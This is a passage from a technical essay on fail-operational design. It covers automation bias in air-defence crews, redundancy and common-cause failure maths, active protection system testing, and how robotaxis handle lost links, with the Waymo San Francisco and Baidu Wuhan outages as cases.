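Mode 1 codes may not have provided the second check on the aircraft's identity that McCarthy suggests. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would presumably have answered neither kind of request. A data link carrying reports from other radars would have been a more independent check.

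McCarthy relied mainly on published summaries, and nobody has tested the thesis's recommendations together. McCarthy also agrees with Hawley on several points, including that crews should learn to recognise and override a wrong classification. Both analyses are needed, because a crew needs both the information a data link provides and the habit of questioning the computer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't point it out, or to do something wrong because the system recommended it.

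*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges in a simulated flight task and responded to events as they occurred. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time. The students were not trained operators and nobody's life was at risk, so the percentages may not apply to a military crew. But the gauges showed the correct information throughout, so displaying it isn't enough to ensure a correct response.

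This also limits what requiring a person's approval can achieve. Hawley and his colleagues say that people have "positive human control" only if they decide to fire using conscious judgement, rather than by accepting the computer's recommendation.

### Designing for the person who has to step in

Very little of the usual design advice has been tested on automatic vehicle defences:

| Measure | Evidence |
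|---|---|
| Show what the system has detected | Tested by Wang and colleagues in a car simulator |
| Show sensor and link health beside the threat picture | Expert advice, supported by accident investigations |
| State what the system can no longer do | Expert advice |
| Rank alarms and keep false ones rare | Expert advice, supported by accidents |
| Provide one clear stop control | Expert advice; the F/A-18 case shows the danger of an ambiguous one |
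| Pass on known faults at shift change | Expert advice, supported by accidents |
| Rehearse degraded modes | Recommended by Hawley and the Defense Science Board; no controlled test on Patriot crews |

A health display should show what a fault means for the crew's decision, like the sector display suggested earlier for a damaged tank. For the battery that shot down the Tornado, the display could have read "Identification from Mode 4 only. A missing reply may be a fault." This message should appear next to the unknown track, where an operator is already looking. The Tornado also needed a better warning system, and the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended changing its IFF installation so that every type of failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

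If one broken power supply sets off 12 alarm messages and each takes 5 seconds to read, reading them all takes a minute, which is all the time the Patriot crew had. The system should combine them into one message about the cause, and give an incoming missile priority over less urgent faults. False alarms also have to be rare enough that operators don't turn off the sound, as one did on the USS Stark.

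A stop control should block every launcher at once, in every mode. Removing the block needs as much care as applying it, so before an operator unblocks a launcher, the display should show what the launcher will do, for example "Ready: will fire automatically at track 14". With such a display, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case might have recognised that his order would fire a missile. On a tank, a stop control would come too late to prevent a first mistaken shot but could prevent a second.

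At a shift change, the outgoing operator should give the incoming one a written list of current faults and explain how each affects identification and firing. The new watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know about the ship's IFF malfunction. The incoming operator could repeat the list back to confirm that it was understood. The list should also include known design weaknesses, since Patriot's operators never learned of its misclassification problems.

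Rehearsal should include faults that the crew doesn't expect. The Defense Science Board called for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training measures based on their interviews, but did not test them. An instructor could disconnect a radar, delay the data link or insert a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed, then record when the crew notices, when they can describe the situation correctly and when they act, to show whether a fast reaction came from understanding or habit.

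Such exercises can also show how far to rely on the crew. If a crew handled 29 varied and independent surprises without a serious mistake, evaluators could be about 95% confident that it could handle at least 90% of similar ones. With five successes, the same confidence would extend only to about 55%. Hawley cautions that extreme situations are hard to reproduce in simulators, so even a crew with a perfect record may do worse in combat.

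## Do the backups fail together?

When a crew can't take over in time, the vehicle depends on the defence's own backups. Fail-operational design relies on something still working after a fault, and engineers usually duplicate parts to make that likely. If two radars are each out of action 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are out only 0.01% of the time. But a second radar adds much less protection if one broken power cable, software error or rainstorm can stop both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent parts.

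### How many channels have to agree

A channel is a complete path from sensor to command. When a defence has several channels, a voting rule sets how many must report a threat before the defence responds. Under a one-out-of-two rule, either channel can trigger the response. A two-out-of-two rule requires both, and a two-out-of-three rule requires any two.

Suppose each channel is out of action 1% of the time and mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a threat. If the channels fail independently, the rules compare as follows:

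| Rule | Threats missed because channels are out | False alarms per million harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | About 2,000 |
| Two-out-of-two | About 2% | 1 |
| Two-out-of-three | About 0.03% | About 3 |

One-out-of-two misses a threat only if both channels are out, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But it raises twice as many false alarms as a single channel, because a mistake by either channel is enough to trigger one. With three channels, three different pairs can be out together, so two-out-of-three misses about three times as many threats as one-out-of-two. But two-out-of-three raises very few false alarms, because two channels have to make the same mistake about the same object.

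A vehicle can use different rules for different responses. A tank might release smoke when either of two sensors detects a threat, but launch an interceptor only when both do.

The voting rule may also have to change after a fault. If one of three channels fails and the system detects the failure, requiring the remaining two to agree raises missed threats to about 2%, while accepting a detection from either raises false alarms to about 2,000 per million objects. Designers have to choose between these options in advance, so voting doesn't remove the disagreement about which error is worse.

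### Hidden faults between tests

The 1% in this example depends on how long faults stay hidden. Reliability engineers call the chance that a channel is already broken when a threat arrives its average probability of failure on demand. The formula is a general form of the earlier calculation for a radar with hidden faults:

average probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults that the system's own checks miss, and T is the time between proof tests, which are inspections thorough enough to find those faults. Higher diagnostic coverage reduces λ.

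Suppose a whole channel, including a launcher that can't fully test itself, has 20 such faults per million hours:

- with a test every 100 hours, 0.00002 × 100 / 2 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- with a test every 1,000 hours, 0.00002 × 1,000 / 2 = 0.01, or 1%

The formula assumes that faults are rare, that every test finds them all, and that repairs take almost no time.

The timing of the tests also affects how often both channels in a pair are out together. If a workshop tests both on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, so they are out together about 0.013% of the time rather than 0.01%. Testing them alternately, 500 hours apart, reduces this to about 0.008%.

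### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that also disable its backups. If each channel is out of action for a fraction p of the time, a one-out-of-two pair is out for approximately

((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. With p = 1% and β = 5%, the result is 0.0095² + 0.0005, or about 0.06%, six times the figure for independent channels. For a two-out-of-three arrangement, the first term is three times as large, and the total is about 0.08%.

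| Arrangement | Test every 1,000 h, no shared failures | Test every 1,000 h, 5% shared | Test every 100 h, no shared failures | Test every 100 h, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.0003% | 0.005% |

Shared failures limit how much extra backups can help. With a beta factor of 5%, extra channels can reduce the time without protection by at most a factor of 20 (1 / 0.05). Adding a third channel that could also trigger the response alone would lower the pair's time without protection only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Testing the existing pair every 100 hours would lower it to 0.005%.

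The beta factor is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. At 20 failures per million hours, engineers would need about five million hours of operation to record 100 failures. If five of those were shared, the true beta factor could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Engineers therefore usually estimate it by judging how well a design separates its channels. A figure based on peacetime maintenance also won't apply in battle, where one explosion can break neighbouring parts.

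### A model without shared failures

Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared ways of combining up to three sensors and four computers in a driverless car. They used a Markov model, which lists every state the system can be in, such as "two sensors and three computers working", and gives each change of state a constant rate. They assumed that a sensor fails on average once in 100,000 hours and a computer once in 10,000, that all failures are independent, and that nothing is repaired.

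These results follow from the model's failure rates:

| Parts that must work | Failed by 1,000 hours | Failed by 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor and the only computer | 10% | 67% |
| Two of three sensors and two of three computers | 2.6% | 70% |
| Two of three sensors and two of four computers | 0.4% | 54% |

Two-out-of-three voting helps a lot at first, but after about 8,100 hours the system with three computers is more likely to have failed than a single computer with no backup. Once one of the three has failed, the vote needs both of the others to work, and a failure in either of two computers is likely to come sooner than a failure in a single one. Adding a fourth computer delays this crossover to about 16,000 hours. Voting is therefore useful for a limited period between repairs, but it is a poor way to make a system last longer without them.

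The most reliable designs in the model needed only one surviving part to work. Julitz and colleagues rejected them because a computer working alone has nothing to compare its output with. They recommend more research on two-out-of-four designs, which they say are found mainly in military, space and nuclear systems. Carmakers would have to decide whether the extra reliability justifies the cost of another computer. The model also doesn't include the danger that two faulty computers could agree and so satisfy a two-out-of-four vote.

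Julitz and colleagues also found that it makes little difference whether the car has two sensors or three, as long as two must work. This result comes largely from their assumption that sensors fail a tenth as often as computers. Their model counts broken sensors but leaves out working sensors blinded by darkness or rain, and it treats a camera, a radar and a lidar as interchangeable. They note that spreading the computers over several control units protects better against shared failures than putting them all in one, but their model doesn't measure that benefit.

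### A model with shared failures

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, included common-cause failures when they compared four fail-operational designs for automated motorway driving:

| Design | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel voting | Three complete channels run different software, and the car follows a command on which at least two roughly agree | Runs longest if healthy channels seldom disagree |
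| Channel-wise checking | A monitor checks the main system and a fallback; any single failure leads to an emergency stop | Runs for a shorter time, but its safety declines slowly |
| Layer-wise checking | The main system and the fallback each have their own checker; the car can drive on if only the fallback fails | Safest over 35,000 hours |
| AD-EYE | A supervisor sets limits for the main system and can hand control to a fallback, which nothing checks | Most likely to end its working life in a safe stop |

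In the main comparison, each complex part fails once in 100,000 hours, and 12.5% of those failures are common-cause. When a complex part fails, it sends wrong output 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. Simple parts, such as the voters, fail once in a million hours and never fail from a shared cause. If no trustworthy command is left, the car makes an emergency stop prepared in advance, which works 85% of the time.

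Designs that keep driving after a failure stay in service longer, but over very long periods they are more likely to end in an unsafe state, because a car that keeps working after losing one channel may become dangerous at the next failure. In three-channel voting, two faulty channels can send the same wrong command and outvote the healthy one, forming a "bad majority". Increasing the share of failures that produce wrong output made unsafe outcomes more common, especially with layer-wise checking.

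Healthy channels can also disagree, because designers give them different software to avoid shared errors. At the highest disagreement rate in the study, once in 10,000 hours, three-channel voting did worst for both safety and time in service, because each disagreement leads to an emergency stop. If 15% of those stops fail, disagreements alone cause an unsafe outcome about once in 67,000 hours (10,000 / 0.15). Different software therefore helps only if the channels still agree closely enough to vote.

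When Drago and colleagues raised the common-cause share from 5% to 20%, every design ran longer on average and ended safely about as often, which seems to contradict the beta factor. (One passage in their paper implies an upper value of 15%.) This happened because they held each part's total failure rate constant, so more shared failures meant fewer separate ones. Three parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours produce their first failure after about 33,000 hours on average if they always fail separately, but after 100,000 if they always fail together.

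The beta calculation instead estimates how often all the channels are out when a threat arrives, assuming mechanics repair each fault at the next test. That is closer to a tank crew's situation, because a longer average life doesn't help them if neither launcher works during an attack.

A long running time can also be misleading. AD-EYE ran longer when more failures produced wrong output, partly because a fault in its unchecked fallback could go unnoticed while the car drove on.

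The study is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting accident rates. Its failure rates are preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and nobody has checked the results against real vehicles. The study also leaves out delays in detecting faults, and it leaves out repairs. A private car driven 300 hours a year would take more than a century to reach 35,000 hours, and would presumably be repaired in that time.

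### What separate parts have in common

Power is the most obvious thing a vehicle's backups might share. Two launchers on the same supply both stop if it fails, however reliable each one is. TWZ's *Thousands Of Army Bradleys Don’t Have The Power* reports that the US Army was adding an auxiliary power unit to some Bradleys so they could run Iron Fist, but expected to leave most of the fleet unchanged.

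Tests can miss this weakness. In the first phase of US testing, most firings against Trophy used a hull and turret that did not power the system, according to DOT&E. Those firings could show whether Trophy intercepted a rocket, but not whether a tank's electrical system would keep Trophy running.

Backups that look separate on a wiring diagram can also fail together if they share cooling or a mounting. Two identical computers in one box will overheat at about the same time if the fan stops. Two sensors on one bracket will both point the wrong way if it bends, and comparing their readings won't reveal the error because they will still agree.

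Copies of a program also share its faults. A second Patriot battery at Dhahran would have had the same clock error if it had run for the same 100 hours. The Navy found that the USS Gettysburg's identification problem was not confined to that ship.

Weather can disable several sensors without breaking any of them, so a beta factor based on equipment failures won't include it. In US tests of Iron Curtain, an active protection system the Army tried on its Stryker vehicles, DOT&E noted limitations in low light and simulated rain. Suppose two cameras each miss 1% of obstacles overall, but all the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time. Each camera then misses half the obstacles in the rain. Even if those misses are independent, both cameras miss 25% of obstacles in the rain. Over all weather, they both miss 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% you would get by multiplying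 their average miss rates.

### When different programs make the same mistake

Writing a second program from scratch doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce by chance.

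Neural networks also have training data in common. If none of the training images shows a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night, two networks trained on them may both fail to recognise one, even if their structures differ. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected ordinary photographs that one image classifier had labelled wrongly and showed them to a classifier with a different structure, trained on the same image collection. It labelled only about 2% of them correctly. The researchers deliberately chose difficult photographs, so this figure doesn't reflect everyday accuracy, but it shows that a different network can be a very poor backup in the cases where the first one fails.

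Training the systems in different ways does help. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared image classifiers and found that their errors overlapped less the more their training methods differed. These studies concern labelling photographs, not driving or intercepting rockets, so it is uncertain how much a vehicle would benefit.

Developers can measure how often the networks in their own system fail together. Suppose two networks each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 0.01% of pedestrians. If the second misses 30% of the pedestrians that the first misses, that shared figure rises to 0.3%, which is 30 times as many. Developers therefore need to test the second network on the first one's mistakes, because they can't work out the overlap from its average accuracy.

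Sensors that work on different principles have fewer errors in common, but they can still share a blind spot. The radar that Perez and colleagues tested backed up the camera well at night, but not for crossing traffic, because both sensors pointed mainly ahead. Another forward-facing sensor of any type would not have solved that problem.

### Iron Fist and the rest of the chain

A backup helps only at the step it duplicates. An interception succeeds if the defence detects the rocket, tracks it, has power at the launcher and fires an interceptor that works, so the four probabilities multiply. If they are 98%, 98%, 90% and 85%, the defence stops 73% of rockets (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85).

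| Improvement | Rockets stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Second, independent sensor for detection | 75% |
| Launcher power raised to 99% | 81% |
| Second interceptor if the first is a dud | 84% |
| Both launcher power and second interceptor | 93% |

These numbers are invented, but dud interceptors and launcher power failures were real problems of this kind in Iron Fist's first US tests on the Bradley. Both occur after detection, so a backup radar would not have prevented them. DOT&E published no separate figures for detection, so it isn't clear how well that step worked. The first phase had up to 50 firings, of which about 70% tested basic performance and the rest took place in more realistic conditions.

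The benefit of the second interceptor in the table also depends on duds being independent. If a manufacturing fault affects a whole batch, the next interceptor may be a dud too. Iron Fist has little room for such failures because once its four rounds are gone, a crew member has to leave the vehicle to reload, according to Defence24's *The US Army is gearing up against drones*.

After poor results in 2018, the contractor substantially redesigned the system. The Army tested it again between February and September 2022, including in rain, mud and urban clutter. DOT&E found that it detected, tracked and intercepted threats better than before but still had "effectiveness deficiencies", which it detailed in a classified report. The contractor had also changed the software and calibration so often during testing that DOT&E could not assess a version representative of production. The Army planned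 to repeat some of the tests.

The Army's own account, Dunn's *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems* (2023), was more positive. It reported improvements in durability and effectiveness and quoted the general in charge as "very pleased", but did not mention the remaining deficiencies. Defense News' *Uncertain fate for active protection on Army's combat vehicles* (2023) reported that an Army official that October called the redesigned system essentially ready for production, though no funding was planned.

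Public test results stop there. DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* lists active protection for the Abrams but not the Bradley, and its *FY 2024 Annual Report* has no entry for either. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, has no article on Iron Fist and lists no evaluation of it that year. The Bradley's active protection was still on DOT&E's oversight list on 30 September 2025, though.

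The Army has bought the system in the meantime. *General Dynamics otorga un contrato de 191 millones a Elbit* (Infobae, January 2026) reported a three-year order worth $228 million for American Bradleys. Defence24 reports that units of the 1st Cavalry Division have received the first vehicles, while the Army still treats Iron Fist as experimental. The order and deliveries show that the Army is confident enough to use the system, but not whether the repeat tests took place or the deficiencies are gone.

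### What it costs to keep backups separate

Using two different types of sensor is often better than using two of the best type. Suppose two identical radars are each out 1% of the time and share 20% of their failures. The pair is out about 0.21% of the time. If an infrared camera that is out 3% of the time replaces one radar, and only 2% of the remaining radar's failures also affect the camera, the pair is out about 0.05% of the time. The mixed pair needs a second set of parts, training and calibration, and its sensors disagree more often. If the camera can't aim an interceptor, it can still provide a warning when the radar fails, but the vehicle can't shoot down the threat.

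Separate power supplies address one of the known causes of Iron Fist's failures, but they take up space and add weight. A small battery beside each launcher could keep it running through a brief interruption, but could not make up for a vehicle that always generates too little power. Duplicating a whole defence is much harder because of the weight. Trophy adds about 5,000 pounds (2.3 tonnes) to the latest Abrams that DOT&E assessed, and Iron Fist adds about 1,780 pounds (0.8 tonnes) to a Bradley.

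Fault injection can reveal connections that the designers missed. Engineers cause a fault in a test vehicle, for example by disconnecting a power supply, and record everything that stops working. A vehicle with four radars, two launchers, two computers and one power supply has nine single faults to test and 36 pairs. The tests take up a vehicle and a test range, and firing live interceptors adds to the expense. They also cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so engineers should add combinations of faults from maintenance records and accidents.

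Proof tests cost time as well as labour. If each test switches the channel off for two hours, the total share of time it is out is

λ × T / 2 + 2 / T

With 20 hidden faults per million hours and a two-hour test every 1,000 hours, the channel is unavailable 1.2% of the time, 1% because of hidden faults and 0.2% because of testing. Testing every 100 hours cuts the share from hidden faults to 0.1% but raises the share from testing to 2%, for a total of 2.1%. The total is lowest, at 0.9%, with a test about every 450 hours. If mechanics test the channel while the vehicle is safely parked in its depot, the two hours don't matter, and more frequent tests are better as long as they don't cause damage.

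Interceptors are the exception, because the only complete test destroys them. An army can fire a sample and judge the rest of the batch from the results. If all 20 in a sample work, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the batch are duds. To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to fire 59 without a failure.

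## What should a vehicle do when its link drops?

Spare parts on board can't replace a lost link, because one end of the link is outside the vehicle. What the vehicle should do next depends on what the link was for.

| Use of the link | Example | After the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | An aircraft reports a missile that is still below a ship's horizon | The ship can still defend itself, but it detects the missile later |
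| Permission | An operator must approve each shot by an uncrewed vehicle | The vehicle can't fire, even if its radar works perfectly |
| Advice | A remote assistant suggests a way round a road closure to a driverless truck | The truck can still drive, but may have to stop if it finds no way round by itself |

In the first section's example, losing the aircraft's report cut the ship's warning time from 133 seconds to 92. Lost data can also make friendly aircraft harder to identify, as happened on the USS Gettysburg.

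Permission and advice can look alike because both are messages from a person, but they differ in what the vehicle does when no message comes. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if a remote assistant doesn't answer, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. So an Aurora truck may need a reply to finish its trip, but shouldn't need one to stay safe. If a vehicle instead waits where it is until someone answers, the answer works as permission, even if the company calls it advice.

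### Noticing that the link has gone

Many links carry a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, even when there is nothing to report. The vehicle restarts a timer each time the signal arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the vehicle treats the link as lost.

A short timeout causes needless stops, because many gaps end by themselves, for instance when a car comes out of an underpass. A long one leaves the vehicle acting on stale data. Suppose an uncrewed supply vehicle stops whenever its link times out, and receives the positions of nearby drones over the same link. It loses the signal 20 times an hour, for 2 seconds on average. If the lengths of the gaps follow an exponential curve, with many short gaps and few long ones, the vehicle stops 20 × e^(−T/2) times an hour, where T is the timeout in seconds:

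| Timeout | Needless stops | Distance a drone flies meanwhile at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 an hour | 20 m |
| 3 seconds | 4 or 5 an hour | 60 m |
| 5 seconds | 1 or 2 an hour | 100 m |
| 10 seconds | 1 in about 7 hours | 200 m |

The vehicle can predict where the drone has gone, but only briefly. A drone that accelerates at 5 m/s² may be 2.5 m from its predicted position after one second and 22.5 m away after three (½ × 5 × t²). An error of 22.5 m is small enough for pointing a camera but far too large for aiming an interceptor.

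One vehicle can therefore use several timeouts. It might stop aiming with outside data after half a second, slow down after 3 seconds, and look for a place to stop after 10. It should also wait for a steady signal before it resumes, or a weak link will make it stop and start repeatedly.

A slow link can still deliver heartbeats, so each message also needs a time stamp. May Mobility, another of the companies Markey questioned, says its system blocks expired commands. Heartbeats also don't show whether anyone is free to answer a question, so the vehicle needs a separate limit on how long it will wait for a reply and a plan for what to do when that time runs out.

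The time a remote assistant takes to answer usually matters more than the network delay. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in the extra tenth of a second. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the difference as a safety risk and cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice. Waymo told the senator that answering a request takes seconds, including the time the assistant needs to look and respond. Another tenth of a second makes little difference to a car standing at a junction.

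### Five responses to a lost link

| Response | A vehicle that uses it | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | A robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant | The car is in a traffic lane or blocks an ambulance |
| Go to a safer place | A driverless truck that pulls off the freeway | No safe place is within reach, or the sensors can't show whether it is clear |
| Continue on local sensors | A tank with an active protection system | The tank needed the link to tell friend from enemy |
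| Return | A camera drone that flies back to its take-off point | Its satellite position is wrong, its battery is low or something is in the way |
| Hold fire | An armed uncrewed vehicle whose operator approves each shot | People nearby depend on it during an attack |

A vehicle can combine these responses. For example, an armed uncrewed vehicle could hold fire, lay smoke and drive into cover, if it can navigate without help.

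Robotaxi companies mostly promise some form of safe stop. Motional says a car that loses its connection during a support session performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Nuro says only that its vehicle comes to "a safe state". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. This is a good objection because a car often asks for help when it can't work out the road ahead, and it may then also have trouble finding a safe place to stop.

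Each response also has to work when many vehicles use it at once. One robotaxi that waits at a junction for ten seconds barely affects traffic, but several waiting there together can block the junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Although nobody was attacking the cars, the outage shows what happens when many vehicles need remote help at the same time.

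Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, gives the company's explanation. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut also produced a "concentrated spike" of requests. The assistants fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

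In January 2026 Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a more detailed account:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals; for several hours its cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, replies slow down, and some cars stay at junctions |
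| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park its cars or bring them back to depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting at dark signals.

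SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. According to its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials said that Waymo cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times and that at least three hindered the emergency services. These cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

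Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers. It told Markey that a car can reject their suggestions, and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. But its California filing says that a car uncertain about a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant has dealt with its request, which means the reply worked as permission to proceed at those junctions. Waymo blames slow replies, not a broken connection, so a heartbeat would probably have shown a healthy link throughout.

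### Why the queue grew

Remote help can quickly fall behind demand. In an invented example, 40 assistants each answer one request a minute, while cars send 100 requests a minute. The queue grows by 100 − 40 = 60 cars a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. If the assistants answer in order, the next car to ask will wait 600 / 40 = 15 minutes.

The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the assistants shorten the queue by only 20 requests a minute and need another half an hour to clear it.

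A real queue can't grow at this rate for long, because the fleet is limited and a waiting car doesn't send new requests. All 829 cars would be waiting in about 14 minutes. But each car that gets an answer may soon reach another dark signal and send another request, which keeps the assistants busy.

| Change | Cars waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 20 more assistants | 400 |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds instead of a minute | About 470 |
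| Cars send half as many requests | 100 |
| Cars send 60% fewer requests | 0 |

Halving the number of requests helps much more than increasing the number of assistants by half. The company can also reduce requests within minutes by telling every car that the power is out, whereas extra assistants have to be trained and available. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

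The order in which assistants answer cars also matters. If one stuck robotaxi is blocking another, the second can't act on an answer until the first has moved, and by then the traffic may have changed. Assistants should therefore deal first with cars that are blocking others, and above all with those in the way of an ambulance or fire engine.

### What the critics said

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The company could not help so many robotaxis at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. About 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, according to Waymo. In the invented example, stopping the requests after two minutes would have left 120 cars waiting instead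 of 600. Suspending the real service would not have stopped the requests immediately, because cars already on the road still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking place.

Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he says regulators should require companies to prove they can handle one. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and if cars couldn't reach the assistants, adding more of them wouldn't help.

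In the same article, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, says she wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports this, because a fleet ten times as large can send ten times as many requests during the same power cut.

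Under SAE J3016, an industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. He has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company could describe almost any stop as a safe state.

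Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes. The power cut might have disabled wireless communications, the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested, or Waymo might have managed an overloaded queue badly. Waymo's account fits the third best. The other two are still useful tests for any company with a fleet, and they need different remedies, because better queue management can't help a car that has no signal or rejects every suggestion.

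### What Waymo and the authorities changed

By the end of January 2026 Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. At the March hearing the company apologised and described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

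These changes address the right problem because they reduce the number of requests instead of relying only on faster answers. But their effect in another large power cut is unproven. Marking a region requires someone to know where the power is out, and it helps only with power cuts. A flood or an earthquake could cause many cars to send other kinds of requests.

Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for its current rule-making. City officials disagreed, saying that first responders should not have to remove robotaxis and that they expected Waymo to follow California's law on driverless vehicles at emergency sites. That law covers communication and geofences, the electronic boundaries that keep cars out of an area. The city now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*,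 a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

Few rules cover remote staff. At the end of March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that no federal standards governed remote assistance in the United States. Companies set their own limits on delay and qualifications for staff, and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles needed help. Markey called for a federal investigation and said he was preparing a bill. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had said after the power cut that it was writing rules to make remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness". Those rules may not cover assistants who only answer questions, although the San Francisco case shows that their answers can decide whether a car moves.

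### The robotaxi failure in Wuhan

A second large failure followed on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, where cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at at least 100. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

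Some passengers were stranded for hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars. A "system failure" could mean a lost link, a fault in a central computer or an error in the cars' software, but so many cars stopping on one evening suggests a shared cause. Stopping in place was a poor response on a fast road.

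China reacted more strongly than the United States had. It suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, barred companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, and told local governments to tighten safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause limits how many cars can fail at once, but those already on the road still need a better way to respond to a failure.

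### When a vehicle can carry on alone

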